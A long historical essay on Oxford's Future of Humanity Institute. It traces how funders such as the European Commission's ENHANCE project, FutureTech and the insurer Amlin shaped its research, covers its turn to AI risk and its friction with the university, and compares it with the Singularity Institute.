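ENHANCE was the institute's first major project, and the European Commission had chosen its subject before the institute existed. The Commission's science and society programme for 2004 called for research on the ethics of enhancing human mental and physical capacities. According to CORDIS, the project answered that call and covered cognition, mood, physical performance in sport and life extension. Ruud ter Meulen of the University of Bristol coordinated it. The institute and the Uehiro Centre shared Oxford's part of the project, which was cognition.

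Stockholm also took part. The James Martin 21st Century School reported that delegates from Stockholm and Oxford met at St Cross College in May 2006 for two workshops, one on cognitive enhancement and one on sport. The return visit was probably in March 2007. The Stockholm Bioethics Centre's press notice *Enhancing Human Capacities* advertises four days of free public talks from 27 to 30 March, with Bostrom among the speakers, but gives no year. The *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* dates an ENHANCE workshop to 27 and 28 March 2007, which is very likely the same event.

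The partners had promised the Commission literature searches, workshops and a conference, followed by academic papers, popular articles and a website. Sandberg built the website and wrote a set of reports in 2007. The Future of Humanity Institute listed their subjects as definitions of enhancement, the technologies for improving cognition, and the ethical questions. There was also a conference in Beijing in 2006, alongside a world congress on bioethics, according to Oxford's Institute for Science and Ethics. The Stockholm organisers expected the project's results to become policy directives for the EU's member states, an ambitious goal for a group of philosophers and a few natural scientists.

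People often write reviews of definitions because a contract requires them. Sandberg says staff tried to produce the "deliverables" while keeping "a protected space" for the questions that really interested them.

The dates suggest that the institute was able to pursue its own questions alongside the Commission's project. Eleven days after the ENHANCE website went up in March 2006, the institute held a workshop on methods for studying big questions. That year Bostrom published one paper on whether running the same mind twice produces twice as much experience, and another on the "singleton", a world order with a single decision-maker at the top. In 2007 the institute ran workshops on brain emulation and existential risk. The Commission had not asked for any of this work. Its money may have helped, because it probably paid for Sandberg in his first year and so left more of the School's grant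 for other people.

### Whether Brussels imposed the subject

Enhancement was already half of the 2005 programme, which weakens the claim that the Commission imposed it. But Bostrom may have given enhancement more room because he expected European money. The Commission's call dated from 2004, and Sandberg's job interview in July 2005 may have been for an ENHANCE post, in which case Bostrom could have known that the money was likely when he wrote the programme. He had long been interested in enhancement, though, and would surely have included it anyway.

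The grant probably had more effect on which kind of enhancement the institute studied. The Future of Humanity Institute's first web page had listed other kinds besides cognition. Bostrom clearly cared about lifespan, since in 2005 he published "The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant", which is about ageing, in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*. But cognition was Oxford's share of ENHANCE, and the institute's best-known enhancement paper is about cognition. Sandberg had a background in memory research, so the work would probably have leaned towards cognition even without the grant. He also wrote about love drugs with Savulescu, so the grant did not confine him to cognition.

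Better evidence comes from the period after 2008, when the European money stopped. The institute continued to work on enhancement for about two more years. Some of this work was older and had been slow to reach publication. Bostrom and Sandberg posted a draft of their review of cognitive enhancement in 2006, and the journal version came out in 2009. But the institute also organised a workshop and a symposium on cognitive enhancement in 2008–10. One may have taken place before the grant ended, but it seems unlikely that both did.

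### What the publication counts show

The institute's first achievements report listed 40 journal papers and another 32 in preparation. The 40 are too many for the staff to have written alone. Ó hÉigeartaigh told Beckstead in 2014 that a researcher typically produced about four papers a year as sole or main author. Judging by their starting dates, Bostrom and his researchers had worked a combined five or six years by July 2007, enough for 20 to 24 papers at that rate. The other 16 or more were probably papers by associates, papers on which a member was a minor author, and work begun before the institute existed. The count is therefore a poor measure of what the School or the Commission got for its money.

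Kaj_Sotala went through the next achievements report, for 2008 to 2010, which highlighted three books and 22 journal articles and mentioned 34 book chapters. Two of the books were the hardback and paperback of *Human Enhancement*, the collection that Savulescu and Bostrom edited. The third was a paperback of *Anthropic Bias*, which Bostrom had first published in 2002. The institute had therefore produced one new book, on enhancement.

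The 22 articles had 59 citations between them when Kaj_Sotala checked in 2011. The review of cognitive enhancement had 39, almost two-thirds of the total. The paper by Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg on tiny probabilities came second with five, and none of the others had more than three.

Citations reflect what other academics noticed, which can be very different from how the staff spent their time. Judged by citations, the institute was mainly a centre for the ethics of enhancement. But enhancement had a large academic audience, while there was hardly anyone to cite a paper on human extinction. The review had also been online for five years, so it had had time to be cited.

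Counting only journal articles would also miss much of the institute's stranger work. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Archived Papers* lists its technical reports, a series for work that was too short, too technical or too far from the mainstream for a journal. Of the nine dated 2008 to 2013, three are about AI, one is about brain emulation, and none is about enhancement. Kaj_Sotala noticed that the achievements report had left out the 2008 brain emulation report, which had 15 citations, more than any of the highlighted articles except the enhancement review.

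The staff did not rank their work by citations either. When Beckstead asked Ó hÉigeartaigh in 2014 for the institute's main achievements, his older highlights included the book and conference on catastrophic risks, the brain emulation report, the paper on tiny probabilities and a short 2005 paper in *Nature*. In that paper, Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark estimated an upper limit on the risk of a cosmic disaster, taking into account that only survivors can make such estimates. Ó hÉigeartaigh mentioned human enhancement only in the final entry, as one of several fields to which the institute had contributed, although he thought the institute had arguably led that field. He did not name the review that had received most of the citations.

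The 2008–10 report also includes staffing details that help explain its totals. Roache had been on maternity leave for a year, and Mandelbaum had been there for only two months. For half of the two years, Bostrom and Sandberg were the only research staff. With so few people, a single review article or workshop could make the institute appear to have changed its focus.

Existential risk came first in the institute's 2005 programme, and Bostrom had published on it before the institute was founded. One reader of Kaj_Sotala's comparison thought that the institute had started with academic respect and moved towards existential risk, while the Singularity Institute was moving in the opposite direction. The citations fit that account better than this history does.

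### The mission statements

The institute rewrote its statement of purpose several times. In October 2005 it planned to study how technology "may change human beings and transform the human condition". By October 2007 its mission was "to pursue big picture questions for humanity". The later statement still mentioned technology as something that might affect the human condition, but no longer mentioned changing human beings.

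A year later the mission was "to bring excellent scholarship to bear on big picture questions for humanity", which Sandberg calls "blander". It did not mention technology. In October 2010 the institute replaced "excellent scholarship" with "careful thinking". In October 2011 it called itself "the leading research centre looking at big-picture questions for human civilization", and said it wanted to clarify the choices that would shape the long-term future. Sandberg calls that version boastful.

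These changes do not closely match changes in the institute's funding. The institute dropped the line about changing human beings while ENHANCE was still running, when a reference to enhancement would have been most useful. The statement of October 2011 does not mention AI or future technology, although the institute had held a conference on AI that January and FutureTech had started in September.

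The later statements are vague enough to cover almost anything the institute might have done, which suited a group that chose its research opportunistically and often did not know who its next funder would be. "Excellent scholarship" may have been aimed at the university, since the School's first three years of funding were about to run out in October 2008, but there is no record of who chose the words.

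The staff were more direct among themselves, agreeing at a strategy meeting in 2011 that the institute was "primarily about improving the future of humanity". In 2014 they noted that perhaps they should add "understanding".

### The turn to AI

Members of the institute had discussed the dangers of AI for years without making it a core part of their academic research. This changed because of a book about existential risk in general that Bostrom started writing in 2009. The chapter on AI was, in Sandberg's phrase, "getting out of hand". The risks from superintelligent machines, especially ones able to improve themselves, turned out to be a much bigger subject than Bostrom had expected. The chapter became a research project and finally the book *Superintelligence*. A study group at the institute discussed the drafts and wrote papers of its own.

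Bostrom does not seem to have had a sponsor for this work. The European project had ended and FutureTech would not start for another two years, so he presumably relied on the School's core grant and private gifts, which left him fairly free to choose his subject. The institute's most important change of direction therefore came from its director's curiosity, when nobody is known to have been offering money for it.

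Enhancement had come to look less important, and according to Sandberg the academic debate had also settled into "relatively fixed positions", so there was less to contribute. The end of ENHANCE must have made it easier to leave enhancement, since nobody owed the Commission any more reports, but it does not explain why Bostrom chose AI.

The work on AI soon began to appear. In 2010, a year before it hired Armstrong, the institute published his technical report on utility indifference, a proposal for making an AI indifferent to certain facts about the world. In 2011 Sandberg and Bostrom, who had written the review of cognitive enhancement, produced a survey of opinion about machine intelligence.

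The institute held its first conference explicitly on AI, Winter Intelligence, from 14 to 17 January 2011. Demis Hassabis, who had just co-founded DeepMind, later one of the world's leading AI laboratories, gave a talk. An early manuscript of *Superintelligence* circulated among the participants.

FutureTech opened eight months later, so its money came after the move to AI. Its full name, the Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology, closely resembles the title of the fourth programme in Bostrom's 2005 plan. Bostrom was already doing the kind of research the School wanted from the programme, and he probably helped to shape the proposal. Nobody has described the negotiations, so he may have heard in 2010 that the School was interested in technology and planned the January conference with that in mind. But this could not explain the chapter he had begun in 2009.

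Without more money, however, Bostrom could do little to move the rest of the institute in the same direction. Mandelbaum, a philosopher of mind, is the only fellow known to have joined between 2009 and the launch of FutureTech. Armstrong arrived in September 2011, the month of the launch, and Dewey in 2012. Sandberg describes both posts as technical AI safety research. FutureTech does not appear to have funded either one. Armstrong was paid from unassigned funds in November 2012, and Alexander Tamas paid for Dewey.

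FutureTech brought Vincent Müller, a philosopher of AI, to the institute, and Sandberg credits him with much of the success of the AI conferences. In December 2012 Oxford hosted AGI-12, one of a series of conferences on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can handle many different kinds of problem. The institute's own conference, on the impacts and risks of such systems, was part of the same gathering, so researchers who hoped to build them and people who worried about the results were in the same city.

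In September 2013 the institute hosted another conference, Philosophy and Theory of AI. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the keynote, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett also took part. Ó hÉigeartaigh said the following spring that the institute's efforts to raise awareness had led Russell to become actively involved in the subject. If he was right, this mattered a good deal, because Russell was an established AI researcher whom others in the field could not easily dismiss as an outside philosopher.

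Bostrom would probably have written about AI without FutureTech, since he had already started. But by 2014 the programme was paying his salary. Without it he might have had to spend much of 2012 and 2013 looking for another grant, and the book could easily have come out later.

### A study of jobs that few had planned

FutureTech also led to quite different research, on automation. Carl Frey, whom the programme probably employed, worked with Michael Osborne, a machine-learning researcher at Oxford, on a new way to estimate which jobs computers could take over. Their paper, *The Future of Employment*, published on 17 September 2013, became famous for its estimate that 47 per cent of jobs may be at risk from automation.

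Sandberg calls this claim "widely cited (and misunderstood)". The figure covers jobs that machines might become able to do, but many people took it as a forecast of job losses. Employers may keep workers whom machines could replace, and new kinds of work may appear.

The 2005 programme did not include employment, and Sandberg cites the employment study as an example of how FutureTech "developed in unexpected directions". The School had asked for research on the social effects of technology, which covers jobs, but there is no sign that it asked for this study. The School's broad terms allowed Bostrom to include a researcher whose interests were very different from his own.

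The work soon outgrew the institute and continued in a separate Oxford Martin programme on technology and employment, which later became one on the future of work. In this case the researchers took up the subject before the School created a programme for it.

It is less clear that the study helped the institute with its main questions. Seven months after it came out, Ó hÉigeartaigh did not mention it to Beckstead among the main achievements of recent years, even though Beckstead's notes treat FutureTech and the institute as one organisation. He named Bostrom's forthcoming book, research on the risks of AI, advice to governments and the growing acceptance of existential risk as a subject. He may not have known how famous the study would become, but he was describing the institute to someone interested in its long-term purpose, and the replacement of office workers by computers was a rather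 different problem from human survival after superintelligence.

### The insurance contract

Amlin brought the problem to the institute. Insurers use mathematical models to estimate how much hurricanes, floods and earthquakes could cost them, and much of the industry uses the same leading models. If insurers all rely on one model that underestimates a certain kind of storm, they will all have too little money when that storm comes, whereas if each used its own model, their mistakes would differ and an unexpected disaster would ruin only some of them. The partners wanted to know whether relying on the same models could cause a collapse across the industry, like the one in banking in 2007–8.

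The researchers also studied how errors survive in models. People tend to check a calculation more carefully when the answer surprises them, so they miss more of the mistakes that produce expected answers. A model can become biased this way even if everyone who works on it is honest. In 2015 the collaboration produced a system for scoring systemic risk.

Amlin's question was somewhat related to the institute's earlier work. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg had raised the worry that risk calculations could be mistaken, and Amlin's question extended that worry to a whole industry. Sandberg still did not see it as a natural fit, and the institute later handed the research to a collaboration with another Oxford group, the Institute for New Economic Thinking.

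The Amlin project also took up many people's time. A photograph from January 2014 in Sandberg's history shows the team. The caption gives only first names, but the seven are almost certainly Nick Bostrom, Nick Beckstead, Sean Ó hÉigeartaigh, Anders Sandberg, Vincent Müller, Andrew Snyder-Beattie and Stuart Armstrong. The institute had about twelve staff that spring, so more than half had some part in the project. Amlin's money would have paid for about four researchers, which suggests that several of the seven worked on it only part-time. But Armstrong and Beckstead wrote one of its reports with Sandberg in 2014, although the institute had hired Armstrong to work on AI safety and Beckstead to work on long-term priorities.

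The Amlin contract is the clearest case of a funder deciding what the institute studied. The staff would almost certainly not have spent three years on insurance models if no insurer had paid them to. The turn to AI was well under way when the contract began in 2013, and it continued during the contract, when Bostrom finished *Superintelligence*. But the insurance work must have taken some of Armstrong's time away from AI.

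By April 2014, the problem that Bostrom had described to donors in 2011 mainly affected his colleagues. Ó hÉigeartaigh told Beckstead that month that Bostrom and Dewey could concentrate almost entirely on what they thought most important. The others could mostly do so too, but under "fairly substantial constraints" from institutional funders.

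## Whether the work would have gone better outside the university

The Singularity Institute worked on the risks of AI from California, with no faculty controlling its appointments and no research council to satisfy. Around 2009 it had about as many paid staff as Bostrom and somewhat less money, so it is the closest available comparison for judging what the Oxford group could have done on its own. LessWrong readers were making this comparison by 2011, because some had to decide which group to support.

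### The count of 2011

Kaj_Sotala was one of those donors. He took his Oxford figures from the institute's achievement report for 2008 to 2010. The Singularity Institute had no such report, so he pieced its record together, mostly from its blog. He ignored fundraising and new hires because he wanted to know what his money would produce.

| Output, 2008–2010 | Future of Humanity Institute | Singularity Institute |
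|---|---|---|
| Papers | 22 highlighted journal articles and 34 book chapters | 15 papers |
| Citations by September 2011 | 59, for the journal articles | 1 |
| Talks | 95 | Not counted, but far fewer |
| Media appearances | About 100 since January 2009 | Not counted, but far fewer |
| Policy advice | 23 groups or events | None listed |
| Events | Three, all academic | A Singularity Summit every year, and others |
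| Visitors | A few academics, including the philosopher David Chalmers | 27 visiting fellows |
| Online writing | Not counted | LessWrong, with over a million visitors, and about a million words of essays by Yudkowsky |

He found Oxford's record "a lot more impressive overall", though less focused on AI. He was less sure where to send his money, because the Singularity Institute had changed so much. Yudkowsky had stopped writing the Sequences, the essays that were possibly the institute's biggest achievement, and Ben Goertzel, its research director, had left.

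The citation count was 59 to 1, but it falls to 20 to 1 without the review of cognitive enhancement, which had little to do with the Singularity Institute's subject.

Commenters on Kaj_Sotala's post also disputed what belonged in the count. SilasBarta pointed out that visiting fellows were an input, and would have counted even if they had done nothing during their stay. JoshuaFox objected to comparing the Summits, which were for a popular audience, with small academic conferences. Shulman said that nearly a thousand people, including investors, scientists and talented students, had come to a recent Summit in New York. He added that some of the Oxford institute's media coverage amounted to a quotation on a side issue.

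The budgets were also hard to compare. A commenter called steven0461 noted that two organisations with equal incomes do not have equal resources if one spends half its income on fundraising. The Oxford institute probably had the advantage in 2009, because the Martin School supplied about half its budget, but its staff also spent time applying for grants, and that time does not appear in any budget.

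Luke Muehlhauser, the Singularity Institute employee who posted as lukeprog, thought his organisation and the Future of Humanity Institute complemented each other. The Oxford institute could produce peer-reviewed papers and university-press books, while the Singularity Institute was free to do "weird things" that drew in new people, such as Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. The two were not entirely separate, since both claimed credit for LessWrong. Kaj_Sotala credited the site to the Singularity Institute because it was largely Yudkowsky's creation.

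The comparison cannot show how much difference the university made, because the people were so different. Bostrom had a doctorate and papers in good journals before the institute existed, and would probably have kept publishing if he had worked in California. Yudkowsky would probably have written the Sequences at Oxford if a panel had accepted him.

### Credibility and converts

The Singularity Institute had trouble impressing outsiders. When GiveWell (2011), an American charity evaluator, interviewed its staff that February, the interviewer had "little sense of whether you have the right team" and saw few impressive achievements, meaning successes at something that many had tried and few had managed. A post at Oxford is that kind of achievement, whether or not it is a good measure of research.

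It was good at winning people over, though. Jaan Tallinn thought its most important contribution by far was to point out the problem of making AI friendly (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011, *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*). It was the first group to bring the problem to his attention. According to its staff, he spent several days going around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal, found none, and became a donor. He later also paid for a university centre.

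### The donors of December 2013

By the end of 2013 the Singularity Institute had become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and LessWrong readers were again comparing it with the Oxford group, this time alongside two newer charities. In *Donating to MIRI vs FHI vs CEA vs CFAR*, Ó hÉigeartaigh replied to the commenter who thought the Oxford institute had taken on its insurance project to survive financially. He conceded much of this, saying that a grant had ended, an application for a follow-on grant had failed, and the institute would have struggled to keep key researchers and staff without the insurer's money.

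But he also thought everyone working on existential risk would benefit if a university institute went after "large pots of funding" that independent groups could not reach. About 80 per cent of the institute's money then came from industry and academic grants. Funders seldom paid for exactly the research its members wanted to do, but usually paid for "something reasonably close". The remaining fifth, from philanthropists, covered public outreach, visitors and thesis prizes. It also paid for one researcher who could work on whatever he or Bostrom considered most important.

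Ó hÉigeartaigh was therefore reluctant to see donors move too much money to Oxford from organisations with fewer options. He said he preferred to raise money from companies "that sponsor rugby teams when they're not sponsoring FHI". Fundraisers rarely say such things, which makes the rest of what he wrote more believable.

Bostrom had complained about the same restrictions in 2011, but Ó hÉigeartaigh was weighing the income as well as the diversion of researchers' time. MIRI's donors shared its aims, so none of its researchers had to study hurricane models, but an independent Oxford group would have had to raise much of its money from the same fairly small set of people. The insurer's £0.9 million was mostly money that the study of existential risk would not otherwise have received, even if only part of the work it funded was relevant.

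Ó hÉigeartaigh was less positive about administration. Academic grants typically paid for salaries, perhaps a workshop, and very little office support, because most philosophy projects need no more. The year before, he had been the institute's staff manager, fundraiser, grant writer, media manager, conference organiser and administrator, as well as one of its researchers. Bostrom also lost research time to this sort of work. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that universities seem to expect the director of a centre to be a manager and networker, which was not the best use of Bostrom's time.

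He also hoped that good research on a mainstream risk would lend credibility to the institute's more speculative work. That is plausible, but he gave no example of it happening.

### A second institute, at Cambridge

In November 2012 the University of Cambridge announced a proposal for a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, founded by Tallinn, the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees. Price argued that if such risks were real, it was a further danger that people did not regard them as a subject for serious investigation. He wanted Cambridge to give them the "academic respectability that they deserve". *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future*, a Cambridge page for donors, likewise describes the goal as applying some of the university's reputation, as well as its intellectual resources, to the problem.

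At first the centre had little except the reputation. The founders, who all had other jobs, announced it before it had premises or long-term funding. Nine months later another Cambridge research centre had agreed to host it, but the new centre's long-term funding was still uncertain. Ó hÉigeartaigh became its acting manager, and a donation from Tallinn bought out part of his time at Oxford. In his August 2013 *Update on establishment of Cambridge’s Centre for Study of Existential Risk*, he reported that Muehlhauser, by then MIRI's director, had offered the centre some of MIRI's volunteers. The Oxford and Cambridge groups had also applied together for a large European grant. The application got through two rounds, but a joint application, probably this one, had failed by the following April.

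Price and Rees already worked at Cambridge, so their choice of university is weak evidence that the work was better done inside one. Tallinn's support is stronger evidence, since he knew the Singularity Institute well and could have given all his support to it instead. Bostrom's support is stronger still, because he had spent seven years inside a philosophy faculty when he encouraged Ó hÉigeartaigh to take the Cambridge job. His institute treated the new centre as a very high priority, partly for the sake of the field's reputation.

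Ó hÉigeartaigh found that a university base did not always bring the freedom Bostrom had. He was too junior to run the Cambridge centre as Bostrom ran the Oxford one, and he answered to a board of professors who mostly worked on other subjects and had quite different ideas. In 2015 he talked to Bostrom about resigning, and Bostrom persuaded him to stay. Looking back, Ó hÉigeartaigh thought Bostrom had been in an enviable position at Oxford and had partly wasted it.

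### Who was to blame for the friction

The institute's complaints about the faculty were mostly about how long things took. Ough writes that Bostrom wanted to hire quickly, hold conferences and work with companies without going through university procedures at each step. One former member of the team told Ough that the institute had once lost a new recruit because the faculty was slow. The best-known complaint concerns a small grant that took 308 emails to reach the institute's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. Staff turned this into a unit of work called "the Oxford". Carrick Flynn, who handled the emails, worked at the institute in later years, when it was much larger.

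The faculty had complaints too. Staff used Gmail instead of the university's system and travelled without filling in risk assessments. Once they bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, leaving the faculty to pay the monthly bill.

The university has said very little about this in public. Chris Timpson, the faculty's chair from 2018, declined to comment to Ough, and the university answered a detailed list of questions with a general statement about reviewing its research structures. The faculty's reasons therefore have to be inferred, but they are not hard to guess. The faculty existed largely to teach philosophy, and an office set up for that also had to process the institute's grants and contracts. Advertised posts and outside assessors slow hiring, but they stop a director from just hiring his friends, and Bostrom had known his best early recruit from a transhumanist mailing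 list. As the legal employer, the university might also have been liable if a researcher had an accident abroad or lost personal data from a private email account.

Some of those rules also protected the institute. The Singularity Institute had no university accountants, and it lost $118,000 to theft, nearly a fifth of its 2009 income, before its staff noticed.

In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of Sandberg's history in April 2024, someone asked why Oxford had been so uncooperative. Ó hÉigeartaigh answered that the largest single cause was probably Bostrom's "garden variety incompetence" in managing the relationship.

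Ó hÉigeartaigh's main example dates from 2011, when he joined. People at the institute saw the philosophy faculty's head of administration as a petty tyrant who blocked everything they tried to do. Ó hÉigeartaigh began meeting him once a month to explain what the institute wanted. Nearly all of it was possible, though sometimes only through a procedure that the institute had not been following, which had caused the administrator a great deal of extra work. After that, the administrator regularly worked overtime to help with deadlines. One Easter Monday he helped sort out a visa problem for a researcher's wife who was stuck at an airport.

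Ó hÉigeartaigh credits Bostrom's stubbornness with protecting the institute's intellectual independence, and does not think he should have given way on what to study. He wishes only that Bostrom had been less stubborn about things like fonts and expensive cups. Ó hÉigeartaigh also comes out well in his own account, and admits that frustration may colour his view. Flynn, who dealt with the same faculty some years later, wrote in the same discussion that "FHI died because Oxford killed it".

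Other insiders support at least part of the charge. Sandberg lists relations with the university first among the institute's failures, and says that it made several serious missteps because it misjudged how other parts of Oxford would take a message. He advises finding "friendly local translators", which fairly describes what Ó hÉigeartaigh did in his monthly meetings. In 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the programme for young researchers, wrote in his resignation letter that Bostrom delegated badly and had put his own research ahead of the institute's relationship with the university. Sandberg and Cotton-Barratt both admired the institute and had no obvious reason to take the faculty's side.

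### Whether the later quarrel tells us about the early years

The faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020. The AI governance group, by then the institute's largest team, left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. According to Bostrom, the university said that it lacked the capacity to manage the institute, and that the decision had nothing to do with the 2023 controversy over an offensive email about race he had written in 1996.

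Most of this has little bearing on the years 2005 to 2013. At its peak the later institute had about forty staff and a grant of up to £13.3 million, and Ough describes it as bigger than the faculty that housed it. Several members told him that relations got worse in 2018. There is no report of a hiring freeze before 2013, or of the faculty turning away a grant. A group with three research fellows could not have created much administrative work.

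The 2011 episode is the exception. Ó hÉigeartaigh recalled that the institute had only four or five staff when he arrived and was already on bad terms with the faculty's chief administrator. So the trouble did not begin with rapid growth or with the money that followed *Superintelligence*. In 2011, one person could fix it with an hour's chat each month, which would probably not have been enough after years of resentment on both sides.

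The Global Priorities Institute, a newer group that also studied very large questions, belonged to the same faculty and outlasted Bostrom's institute. The faculty evidently could tolerate research on the long-term future. Ough calls the newer group less zany and more academically legible, so it may have survived because its papers looked more like philosophy, because it was easier to deal with, or both.

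### What independence would have required

Bostrom could not have used Martin's money to set up on his own in 2005, because Martin gave it to Oxford. He would have needed private donors from the start. Private individuals gave the institute £760,000 before 2016, or about £76,000 a year over ten years, enough to pay for one researcher at 2014 rates.

An independent institute might have raised more than that, since the irrelevant work and the awkward route for donations had put donors off. The Singularity Institute, a small group with no university, raised over $600,000 in a year. But its supporters were paying for work on AI, which was not yet a core part of Bostrom's research programme in 2005. With their funding, he might have followed their preferences instead of the European Commission's and reached AI sooner, probably with less work on enhancement and fewer journal papers.

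The case for leaving became stronger as the institute became better known. Cotton-Barratt suggested in the 2024 discussion that the institute had drawn prestige from Oxford and later given back more than it took. By 2021 the governance group had its own reputation, which it could keep when it left, and Sandberg says the group has since had great success. But it had spent its first four years at Oxford, so its success is better evidence for leaving at the right time than for never joining.

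Even during the freeze, Bostrom's staff were reluctant to give up their connection to Oxford. They discussed leaving the university, joining one of its colleges, or moving to the physics faculty, but none of these happened. Bostrom told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020, when he had been running the institute at Oxford for about fourteen years.
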